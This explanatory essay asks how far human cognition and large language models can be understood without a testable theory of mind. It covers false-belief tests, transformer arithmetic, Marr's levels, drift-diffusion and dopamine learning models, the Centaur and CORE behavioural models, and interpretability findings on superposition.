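# Understanding Human Cognition and Large Language Models Without a Testable Theory of Mind

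## What is the problem, and what would count as understanding?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a given text, one short piece at a time. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on such models. The companies that build them can inspect every number the program stores and every multiplication and addition it performs to produce a reply, but they cannot fully explain how it gets from the question to the answer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes on its research page about the insides of these models, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

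People cannot give a full account of themselves either. Someone asked for the capital of France says "Paris" at once, without knowing what search through memory, if any, produced the word. A shortage of data might explain why the brain is hard to understand, since nobody can record every neuron in a living person, but researchers can record every number inside a language model. *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain and a separate electrode for each neuron. Yet the numbers alone do not explain the model's behavior, and reading them helps little in predicting how it will respond to a new prompt.

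Researchers often call language models "black boxes". *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) distinguishes two complaints behind this label, that nobody can look inside the models and that nobody has finished making sense of what is there. The first is true for a customer who sends text to a company's server and gets text back, but anyone who has the model's stored numbers can examine it layer by layer. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) uses "black box" to mean that people cannot easily interpret a model's operations even when they can inspect them.

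### Two meanings of "theory of mind"

A philosopher or neuroscientist who asks for a theory of mind may want an account of how a mind turns what it takes in and remembers into thought and action. If the account is precise enough to test, "theory of cognition" is a clearer name for it, and nobody has a complete one. Psychologists usually use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and so predict what they will do. Most children have this ability, which is more plainly called mindreading.

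Psychologists use a false-belief test to study mindreading in children. They tell the child a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. They then ask the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" has kept Sally's mistaken belief separate from what the child knows to be true.

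Language models pass such tests too. The philosopher Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, describes a version that Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave to OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Alice saves a photo in one folder of a shared Dropbox. Bob moves it to another folder without telling her, and Dropbox sends no notice. GPT-4 answered that Alice would most likely look in the original folder, and correctly explained that she had no reason to expect the move. Winnie Street and colleagues later tested GPT-4 and human adults on questions that nest mental states (I know that you believe that I want, and so on). With six nested states, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and the adults 82%.

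These answers are correct, but there is more than one way to reach them, even for the child. On one account, which psychologists call the theory-theory, people have an unspoken theory of what causes behaviour, including principles like "belief and desire combine to cause action", and use it to work out what Sally will do next. On the rival simulation account, people use their own minds as a model, imagining themselves in Sally's place and seeing what they would do. Both accounts predict the answer "the basket", so that answer doesn't show which account is right.

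There are further possible explanations when a language model answers correctly. It might have memorised the story, since the Sally-Anne test appears widely in the text that such models learn from. Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that minor changes to the stories made the older GPT-3.5 do much worse, which suggested memorisation. Tiehen proposes that a model may instead have learned the statistical relations among words such as "belief" and "intention" without representing the mental states they stand for. It could then answer questions about new stories correctly using a different process from the one humans use.

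Tiehen then concludes that language models have no mindreading ability at all, which is far more doubtful. This conclusion rests on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that no system can learn about causes purely from statistical data. Tiehen acknowledges that other researchers dispute the claim as it applies to language models, and assumes it to see what follows. The point about the test does not depend on Pearl's claim.

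Failure on a test can also mislead. According to an essay on animal and machine minds in the magazine Asterisk, gibbons once seemed incapable of using tools because they ignored the ones experimenters laid on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poorly suited to picking things up off the ground. When experimenters hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily.

### How a language model produces a word

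If answers alone do not show what process produced them, the next step is to examine that process directly. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, and the arithmetic of a transformer is not hard to follow.

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, it looks up a long list of numbers called a vector. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position in the text that every later stage reads from and adds to.

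The stream then passes through a stack of layers, often dozens. A layer typically has two parts. One of these, attention, moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to and including the current one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. In "The capital of France is", the stream at "is" starts with no information about France. Attention can bring information from "capital" and "France" to that position, where the model has to produce the next word.

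The other part, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of units called neurons, by loose analogy with nerve cells. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, its activation, and then, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, adds that number times one fixed vector back into the stream. If *x* is the stream, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the activations, and *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the fixed vectors, the whole step is

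*x* (new) = *x* + *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

The inputs that activate a neuron and the neuron's effect on the output are separate facts about it. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), gives an example from a small Llama model. One neuron pushes the output towards the token "John" both when the text concerns a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron did not mention "John".

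After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The usual formula raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program picks a token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the procedure for the next token.

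Nobody chose the vectors or the other stored numbers. Engineers call these numbers parameters or weights, and a model can have billions or even trillions of them. They start out random. During training, the model predicts the next word of some existing text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Developers usually then train the model further on conversations and tasks, again adjusting the numbers automatically. So engineers can specify the arithmetic exactly, but they didn't write whatever method the finished network uses to recall a capital or solve an equation.

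### Predicting, controlling and explaining

"Understanding" a system can mean being able to predict, control or explain it, and people who can do one of these easily assume they can do the others. Tiehen borrows an example from the economists José-Antonio Espín-Sánchez, Salvador Gil-Guirado and Nicholas Ryan, who studied church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. In the month after a church there held prayers for rain, the daily chance of rain was 71% higher than at other times.

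A farmer in Murcia could therefore have used the prayers as a forecast. The economists do not think that the prayers brought the rain. Drought led people to pray, and in that region the weather conditions that make up a drought also tended to lead to rain later. Pearl's notation keeps the two readings apart. Writing P(rain | prayer) for the probability of rain given that one *observes* prayer, and P(rain | do(prayer)) for its probability if someone *steps in and makes* the prayer happen, the economists' account amounts to

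P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

Praying for rain the day before a softball game would not get it rained out. The drought explains the pattern in the records, but knowing about it does not let anyone control the weather.

Control without explanation is just as common. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compared work on language models to gardening. A person can plant, water and weed, get tomatoes every summer, and still have to ask "how on earth does that tomato plant work?" Training a language model is control in this sense, and so is editing its activations while it runs, which lets researchers see what depends on a given part. The results of such edits can be puzzling. Even when researchers have strong evidence that a concept is located in one part of a model, they can sometimes change what the model has stored about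 it by altering a different part.

Anyone with a copy of a language model can easily predict its behaviour almost perfectly by running it on a prompt and reading the probability of every possible next token, but this doesn't explain the behaviour. An explanation should let someone predict, without running the model, what kind of question it will get wrong and what change would correct the error.

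### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, sorted these questions in a way cognitive scientists still rely on. He held that understanding any device that processes information requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

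Marr used a cash register as an example. At the computational level, it adds prices, so bread for $3.80 and milk for $2.45 come to $6.25. It adds because addition fits what people expect from a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the items makes no difference, paying for them in two piles costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. If the register multiplied instead, a single free item would bring the whole bill to zero.

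The machine still needs a procedure. It might store the prices as decimal digits and add them from right to left: 0 and 5 make 5; 8 and 4 make 12, so write 2 and carry 1; 3, 2 and the carried 1 make 6. Or it might start at 380 cents and count up one cent at a time, 245 times. Both procedures give 625, so correct totals can't show which one the machine uses, but its mistakes might. A machine that drops the carry charges $5.25, which is a dollar short, while one that misses a step of the count is one cent short. The counting machine also takes longer when the price of milk goes up, because it has more cents to count.

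At the implementation level, gears, transistors, or a shop assistant with a pencil could carry out either procedure. Someone with a complete drawing of the gears would still have to work out that they add, and could not learn from the drawing why a shopkeeper wants them to.

Engineers fully know a language model's implementation level. They also know its training goal, which resembles a computational-level description but explains little, because "predict the next token" applies equally to a sonnet and a tax calculation and doesn't show how the model handles either. Nobody fully knows the algorithmic level. Davies and Khakzar point out that without some interpretation, one can describe that level only trivially, by calling the vectors the representations and the entire run of arithmetic the algorithm.

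Researchers disagree about how much of this level they have already recovered. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), from the AI company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron responses in one mid-sized model have one main job, though Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical follow-up that Cammarata co-wrote, likewise found neurons "concisely describable". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied to the essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The two figures are less contradictory than they look, because knowing what the parts represent is different from knowing how they work together. Labeling every wheel of a cash register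 ("tens digit", "hundreds digit") would be a real discovery, but it would not explain how the machine carries.

At the implementation level, scientists know less about the brain than about a language model. Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a human brain, which has tens of billions of neurons. Biologists mapped the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in the 1980s, and Henry notes that people still argue about what the wiring does and why. At the computational level, scientists can state the problem for some abilities, such as recovering the shape of an object from the image on the retina. It is much harder to state what the mind computes when someone decides whether to trust a stranger. Scientists' knowledge of the procedures is as incomplete for the brain as for the language model.

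A full understanding would supply those procedures and tie them to the levels above and below. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued something close to this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's old aim as breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how those components interact to produce behaviour. Over the past year, the team has moved much of its effort to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

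Without a testable theory of mind, people who deal with minds and models rely on causal heuristics. The term has no fixed technical meaning, but here it means a rule of thumb that links a cause to an effect in a mind or model without explaining how the cause produces the effect. "Lack of sleep makes people forgetful" is one example. Another is that users of OpenAI's GPT-3 found that it often failed at mathematical word problems and did better if they added "Let's think step by step" to the question. Anyone could use that trick without knowing what the extra words changed inside the network.

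## Can anyone explain how human cognition works?

Scientists can explain some small pieces of human cognition well. They have equations for how people choose quickly between two options and for how people and animals learn from rewards, and those equations make predictions that experiments could have contradicted. Nobody can explain how such pieces work together when someone plans a holiday, follows an argument or understands a joke.

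### How people make a quick choice

In a common experiment, a person watches a cloud of moving dots and presses a key to report whether most of them are going left or right. People usually answer in about a second, and they are sometimes wrong. The standard explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. On this model, the person takes in noisy evidence moment by moment, keeps a running total, and responds as soon as the total reaches one of two boundaries. Over each very short time *dt*, the total *x* changes by

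*dx* = *v* *dt* + *s* *dW*

Here *v* is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence builds up for the correct answer. The term *dW* is random noise that averages zero, and *s* sets its size. The boundaries lie at 0 (the wrong answer) and *a* (the right one), and the total starts at *z*, between them. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* describes a version in which the observed response time also includes a "non-decision time" for steps such as preparing and making the movement.

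Each parameter stands for a separate cause, so the model predicts which parameter should change when an experimenter changes one of those causes. According to *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy*, better information in the stimulus should change the drift rate, while instructions to be fast or careful should change the distance between the boundaries. If one answer is right more often than the other, the starting point should move towards that answer's boundary.

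When the total starts halfway between the boundaries and *s* is 1, there are exact formulas for the results:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*av*))

mean decision time = (*a* / 2*v*) × (1 − *e*^(−*av*)) / (1 + *e*^(−*av*))

With *a* = 2 and *v* = 1, the person is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds to decide. If the dots become harder to read and *v* falls to 0.5, accuracy drops to 73% and the decision takes 0.92 seconds. If the dots stay the same but the person hurries, so that *a* falls to 1, accuracy also drops to 73%, but the decision takes only 0.23 seconds. Someone who counted only the errors could not tell whether the dots were harder to read or the person was hurrying.

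How the brain does this is less clear. In the 1990s, Michael Shadlen and William Newsome found neurons in a monkey's parietal cortex that fired faster as evidence about the dots accumulated, much like the running total in the equation. But when Leor Katz and colleagues silenced that area in 2016, monkeys judged moving dots about as well as before. There are also rival equations. One is the linear ballistic accumulator, in which evidence rises in a straight line without moment-to-moment noise. *The Mapping Between Transformed Reaction Time Costs and Models of Processing* compares it with the drift-diffusion model and, for its purposes, treats the two as producing similar behaviour. So psychologists have good reason to think that people accumulate evidence up to a threshold, but they are less sure how.

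### How dopamine tracks surprise

The other success concerns learning. In 1972, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from the difference between the reward they get and the reward they expected. If *V* is the expected reward and *r* the actual one, then

δ = *r* − *V*

*V* (new) = *V* + αδ

where δ is the prediction error and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5 and a rat that expects nothing gets a food pellet worth 1 after each tone. Its expectation rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and it learns less each time because the pellet surprises it less.

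Computer scientists later extended the formula to events that unfold over time:

δ = *r* + γ*V* (next moment) − *V* (this moment)

The number γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In this version, a prediction error can occur before any reward arrives, because a signal that a reward is coming raises the amount of reward expected.

Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys. At first, these neurons fired when a monkey got an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the signal came and the juice didn't, their firing dropped below its usual rate at about the time the juice was due. In 1997, Schultz and the theorists Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the formula gives this pattern. δ is positive when the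 signal comes unexpectedly, zero when fully expected juice arrives, and negative when expected juice doesn't arrive.

These recordings showed only correlations, but Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues ran an intervention in 2013. Rats normally learn little about a new signal if an old one already predicts the reward. When the researchers activated the rats' dopamine neurons at the time of the expected reward, the rats learned about the new signal too.

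Researchers still dispute whether dopamine carries a prediction error. In a rival model, ANCCR, an animal that receives a reward looks back for its likely cause, and dopamine marks the link between the two. In the experiments in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, dopamine began responding to the signal after about 25 trials in which the reward was omitted, but began to dip for a missing reward only after about 107. Under the standard prediction-error model, the two responses should develop together, or the dip should come first. Modified versions of that model may still fit the result.

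The evidence is mixed. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced extra rewards weaken the link between a signal and its reward more than extra rewards announced by another signal do. They took this as evidence for prediction errors. Defenders of ANCCR reply in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that animals may treat the two signals as alike, in which case ANCCR can also explain the result.

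### Where the pieces stop joining up

Some of these pieces can be combined. When someone chooses between two slot machines, the learning formula can give an expected value for each, and the difference between the values can set the drift rate. The combined model then predicts which machine the person will pick and how long the choice will take.

That works because the experimenter has already decided what the options are and what counts as a reward. A person thinking about whether to change jobs has to come up with the options, imagine how each would turn out, and weigh a better salary against a longer commute. The equations apply only after most of that work is done. They explain even less about how people understand sentences they have never heard before.

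Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made a similar complaint in his 1973 paper *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*. He listed about 60 effects that psychologists had discovered and the either-or questions they were trying to settle with them, such as whether people search memory one item at a time or all at once. Newell doubted that answering more of these questions would ever explain how the mind works. He wanted psychologists to build complete models of how people perform a task, and ideally a single model that could perform many tasks.

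Psychologists returned to the problem after a large project in 2015 repeated 100 published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats. Many researchers responded by calling for larger samples and study plans published in advance. In 2019, Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky argued that psychology also had a "theory crisis". In their view, many theories were connected so loosely to the hypotheses researchers tested that a failed prediction was weak evidence against the theory.

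In 2021, Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann suggested three reasons why good psychological theories are hard to develop. Psychologists have few well-established effects to explain, often cannot be sure that a questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure, and find it hard to change one mental state without changing others. If they are right, writing vague theories as equations would solve only part of the problem. Researchers working on the drift-diffusion model had decades of reliable data on speed and errors, but they have no comparable data for most of what people think about.

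### Attempts at a general theory

Newell's own answer was the cognitive architecture, a program with a fixed set of memories and processes that is supposed to perform any mental task. The best known are Soar, which Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and ACT-R, which John Anderson developed. When Soar doesn't know what to do next, it sets itself a smaller problem, solves it and stores the solution as a new rule, so it is faster the next time. ACT-R combines rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that" with a memory for facts. The base level of activation of a fact in that memory is

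*B* = ln(*t*₁^(−*d*) + *t*₂^(−*d*) + …)

where each *t* is the time since the person last met or used the fact, counted once for every occasion, and *d* is usually 0.5. Facts that someone has used often and recently are therefore easier and faster to recall.

The main objection is that an architecture leaves too much to the person using it. Researchers typically write rules for each new task by hand, and if the program then behaves like a person, those rules may be the reason. If it fails, they can rewrite the rules and keep the architecture. Defenders reply that the architecture's fixed parts still rule out some behavior. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of memories that become more available just because time passes, which no serious theory of cognition allows. ACT-R's equation does forbid this, since every term shrinks as *t* grows. The reply is convincing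 for memory, where the equation determines the behavior, but less so for complicated reasoning in which a researcher has written most of the steps.

Supporters of the "Bayesian brain" start from the problem the mind has to solve. They propose that the brain combines what it already expects with new evidence roughly as probability theory recommends. In an experiment that Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published in 2002, people judged the height of a ridge by sight and touch at once. The best estimate weights each sense by its reliability:

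weight on sight = (1/σ²_sight) / (1/σ²_sight + 1/σ²_touch)

where σ² is the variance of the estimates from each sense. If the variance is 1 for sight and 4 for touch, sight should get 80% of the weight. When the experimenters made the visual image noisier, people relied more on touch, by about as much as the formula predicted.

Ernst and Banks measured each sense separately before predicting the combination, so they had little room to adjust their prediction. In many other studies, researchers choose the person's prior expectations to fit the behaviour. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called such explanations "just-so stories" in 2012, because almost any behaviour can look optimal if researchers are free to choose the expectations and goals. Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied that the Bayesian approach is a framework for building models, and that experiments can refute the individual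 models. This is a fair defence of the research, but it means no single result can show that the brain as a whole is Bayesian.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle is still more general. It applies to any living thing that maintains itself, and describes its perception and action as keeping down a quantity called free energy:

*F* = −ln *p*(*o*) + D(*q* ‖ *p*)

The first term measures how surprising an observation *o* is under the organism's model of the world. The second measures how far its current beliefs *q* are from the beliefs that the model and the observation would justify. Because the second term is never negative, *F* is an upper limit on surprise, and lowering *F* lowers that limit. Someone who hears a noise at night can lower *F* by revising a belief (it was the cat) or by getting up to look.

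Critics object that the free-energy principle can describe anything an organism does. Friston has accepted that nobody can falsify it, and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which is a way of writing physical laws. The testable claims come from more specific theories that use the principle, such as predictive coding, in which higher brain areas send predictions to lower ones, which send back errors. Experiments can provide evidence against predictive coding, but that evidence would not refute the free-energy principle.

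### What wiring diagrams have explained

Other scientists begin with the brain's physical parts. A connectome, such as the one for the worm *C. elegans*, is a map of which neurons connect to which. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton activated individual neurons in living worms and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often didn't travel as the researchers expected from the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without passing through the mapped connections.

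Maps of the fruit fly's nervous system have proved more useful. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with nearly 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation, switched on the neurons that taste sugar, and correctly predicted which other neurons help the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of the fly's visual system, but had to estimate the unknown properties of its cells by training the network to detect motion. Many of the simulated neurons then responded like real ones. In October 2025, another team released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, which lets researchers trace paths from the senses to the muscles.

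For mammals, the maps cover only fragments of the brain. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The team had also recorded about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, and found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect to each other. This finding shows something about how the cortex is organised, but it doesn't explain how the mouse recognises anything. The map also shows the connections at only one point in time, and connections change as a mouse learns. The feeding simulation worked largely because the researchers already knew what behaviour to look for and where the signal came in.

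### Centaur, a model trained on people's choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict behaviour across many tasks without starting from a theory. They assembled a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and any feedback. They then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, training it a little further on these transcripts to predict only the human choices. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the total. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor. They called the resulting model Centaur.

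For the main test, the team held back 10% of the participants from training. Centaur then predicted each of these people's next choice from what they had done so far. Each model's score is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choices people actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, ordinary Llama 0.58, and the specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments the team compared.

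Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on tasks outside its training data. In one game, players choose routes to find treasure. The training data included a version with spaceships, and the new version had magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51 (lower is better), against 0.61 for a specialised model. In a slot-machine game with three options, when the closest training games had two, it scored 0.42 against 0.98. On logical reasoning questions, which the team had deliberately left out of the training data, it scored 1.65. This was better than Llama's 1.92, but a much weaker prediction than in the games. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice also helped predict how long people took to make it, and its activations were better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of people playing the treasure game.

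Later work supports the claim that Centaur generalises. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) built a dataset 3.5 times larger, Psych-201, and tested Centaur on tasks from it that the model had not been trained on. Centaur again predicted people better than the language model it was built from, although the average effect was modest (0.28 standard deviations). Predicting particular people is harder. Giving language models a participant's age, education, nationality and questionnaire results made almost no difference to the accuracy of their predictions of that person's choices.

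Critics soon found that some of Centaur's behaviour looked nothing like a person's. Science (2025) reported that Bowers, who had earlier criticised Bayesian explanations, tested Centaur with colleagues and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. Centaur would also give reaction times of one millisecond when prompted to. The digit recall is easy to explain, because a transformer's attention can reach back to every earlier token and nothing forces it to forget. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human cognition, and that its developers never severely tested it on the effects that matter to psychological theory.

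Other critics asked what information Centaur was using. People's choices follow patterns, such as pressing the same key several times in a row, and a model can use these patterns to predict choices without information about the task. Xie and Zhu found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur beat specialised models even when they removed the task but kept the history of choices. When they removed the history, Centaur did worse than the specialised models on some tasks.

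In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) altered the text of four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, or deleted everything except the person's past key presses. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two of the four when only the key presses remained. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

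The key-press result is good evidence that part of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns that have little to do with the task. The false instruction shows less, because Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do next, and the rest of the transcript makes clear that the person is not pressing J every time. A human reader making the same prediction would ignore the instruction too. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using the instructions to some extent. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the study does not refute the wider research programme but does "shift the burden of proof".

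In a more damaging test, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, gave Centaur no human history and let it play on its own, with each of its choices and their results feeding into the next. In one game, one slot machine paid out 80% of the time and another 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swapped. People notice such a change within several rounds and switch. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the machine that now paid more, and in some runs it kept choosing the old one to the end.

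A program can predict a person's choices well but fail to produce human-like choices on its own. Suppose it always guesses that a person will repeat their last choice. It will be right on most rounds, because people mostly repeat themselves, but when it plays alone, it will never switch. Predicting the next choice is easier than producing a whole sequence of human-like choices, because the person's earlier choices already reflect what they have learned.

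Binz and colleagues had run some tests of this stronger kind themselves. In a game that measures how people explore unfamiliar options, they found that Centaur earned and explored about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same game and found that, unlike people, Centaur did not explore more when it had more rounds left. Both results may be right because the two groups measured different things, but the game was designed to reveal the effect that Namazova and colleagues looked for. On a card-sorting test outside the training data, Centaur also made many more errors than people, often by sticking to a rule after it had changed.

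### Does predicting people explain them?

The two sides agree about explanation more than the headlines suggest. Marcel Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories. Gary Lupyan of Indiana University told the newspaper that cognitive scientists want understanding rather than prediction. Orr and colleagues, several of whom work on cognitive architectures, go further and argue that Centaur leads away from a theory of cognition because it proposes no mental mechanisms. They point out that the same training method could fit the behaviour of imaginary people whose memories improve over time. Centaur's success therefore does little to explain why real people's memories get worse.

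A good predictor can still help someone find an explanation. Binz and colleagues showed this using an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing four expert ratings of each. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible strategy, in which people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. As a formal model, this strategy fitted the choices better than the models in the original study but much worse than Centaur. It scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a measure where lower is better.

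The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the strategy missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict tie-break rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the score improved to 71.7, about as good as Centaur's. Centaur's predictions helped them see that there was still something to explain and where to look for it, but the explanation is a short rule that a psychologist can test on new products and experts.

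Binz has since tried building a general model from known psychological principles. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, call it CORE. It has several layers of memory, each of which stores associations between a cue, or "key", and some content. Leaving out the details, each memory changes at every step by the rule

memory (new) = forgetting × memory (old) + learning rate × prediction error × key

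The prediction error is the difference between what arrives and what the memory would have retrieved, which is Rescorla and Wagner's idea again. The forgetting and learning rates depend on the context. Binz and Schulz fitted this single model, CORE, to about seven million choices from 137 experiments. It predicted new sessions better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, with roughly a hundred-thousandth as many parameters. The published Centaur had been trained only on the older, smaller dataset, so CORE may have had an advantage in some of those studies.

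CORE also did well when it played alone, where Centaur had done poorly. It reproduced 50 of the 67 effects that Binz and Schulz checked, including all 11 concerning exploration. When they removed the layers and kept a single memory, it reproduced only 22. When they removed forgetting instead, it reproduced 42. CORE is much closer than Centaur to what Newell asked for in 1973, because researchers can remove a principle and see which human behaviours disappear.

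Even so, the equation explains less than it seems to, because training sets the numbers that determine what each layer stores and when it forgets. Binz and Schulz had to study those numbers afterwards, much as researchers do with a language model. They found that some parts of CORE's memory lasted longer during a game and reset when a new one began, which resembles how people divide experience into events. CORE was weakest on language and social judgment, where it reproduced 7 of 12 effects. For example, it did no better than chance at picking out ungrammatical sentences. Binz and Schulz suggest that this is because CORE was trained only on transcripts of experiments, while people come to experiments with a lifetime of knowledge. Centaur gets some of that knowledge from Llama, in a form that psychologists can't yet interpret.

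## What has been found inside large language models?

Language models are trained to predict the next token, but as with Marr's cash register, knowing the task doesn't settle which procedure carries it out. That procedure still needs explaining, although some people think that saying a model "just predicts the next token" leaves nothing to explain.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer solely to predict the next move in the board game Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves, with no description of the board, but they found the state of each square in the model's activations. When they edited those activations to change the colour of a piece, the model began predicting moves that were legal on the edited board.

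Neel Nanda and colleagues recovered a complete procedure in 2023 from a tiny transformer. They had trained it to add as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 112 + 3 = 2. The network turned each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* is a whole number of turns divided by 113, and combined the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

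It then scored each possible answer *c* by adding up cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) for a handful of values of *w*. Each term is highest when *c* is correct. This method would be hard to guess from the training goal alone.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object to the word "just" in the claim that LLMs just predict the next token. By the same reasoning, they say, humans are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected their ancestors for leaving descendants. They accept that the comparison is imperfect, since our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than a collection of online text. But people wrote most of that text for their own reasons, and a model that captured those reasons would predict it better. Hussain and colleagues also point out that several theories, including Bayesian ones, treat prediction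 as the brain's central task, and that developers now train most chatbots further with human feedback and other rewards.

The rebuttal shows that a system with a simple goal need not be simple itself. It doesn't show that language models think, and Hussain and colleagues say they make no positive case either way. They also leave aside more substantial objections, such as the argument that a system cannot learn the meaning of language from training on its form.

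### Why single neurons looked unreadable

For years, researchers who looked for a model's procedure in its individual neurons got discouraging results. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers at Anthropic found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in the older GPT-2. According to the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, these explanations accounted for more than half the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons.

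A polysemantic neuron has several seemingly unrelated functions. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains why a network would need this, using an example with 1,000 neurons. If each neuron stood for one concept, the network could represent at most 1,000 concepts, far too few for a model that has to handle most of what people write about.

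Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 how a network can get around this limit. A network with only two dimensions, like a flat sheet of paper, can store three features by giving each one an arrow, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, measuring along its arrow gives 1 and along each of the others gives −½. Many networks then apply a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The readings become 1, 0 and 0, which match the actual strengths of the three features.

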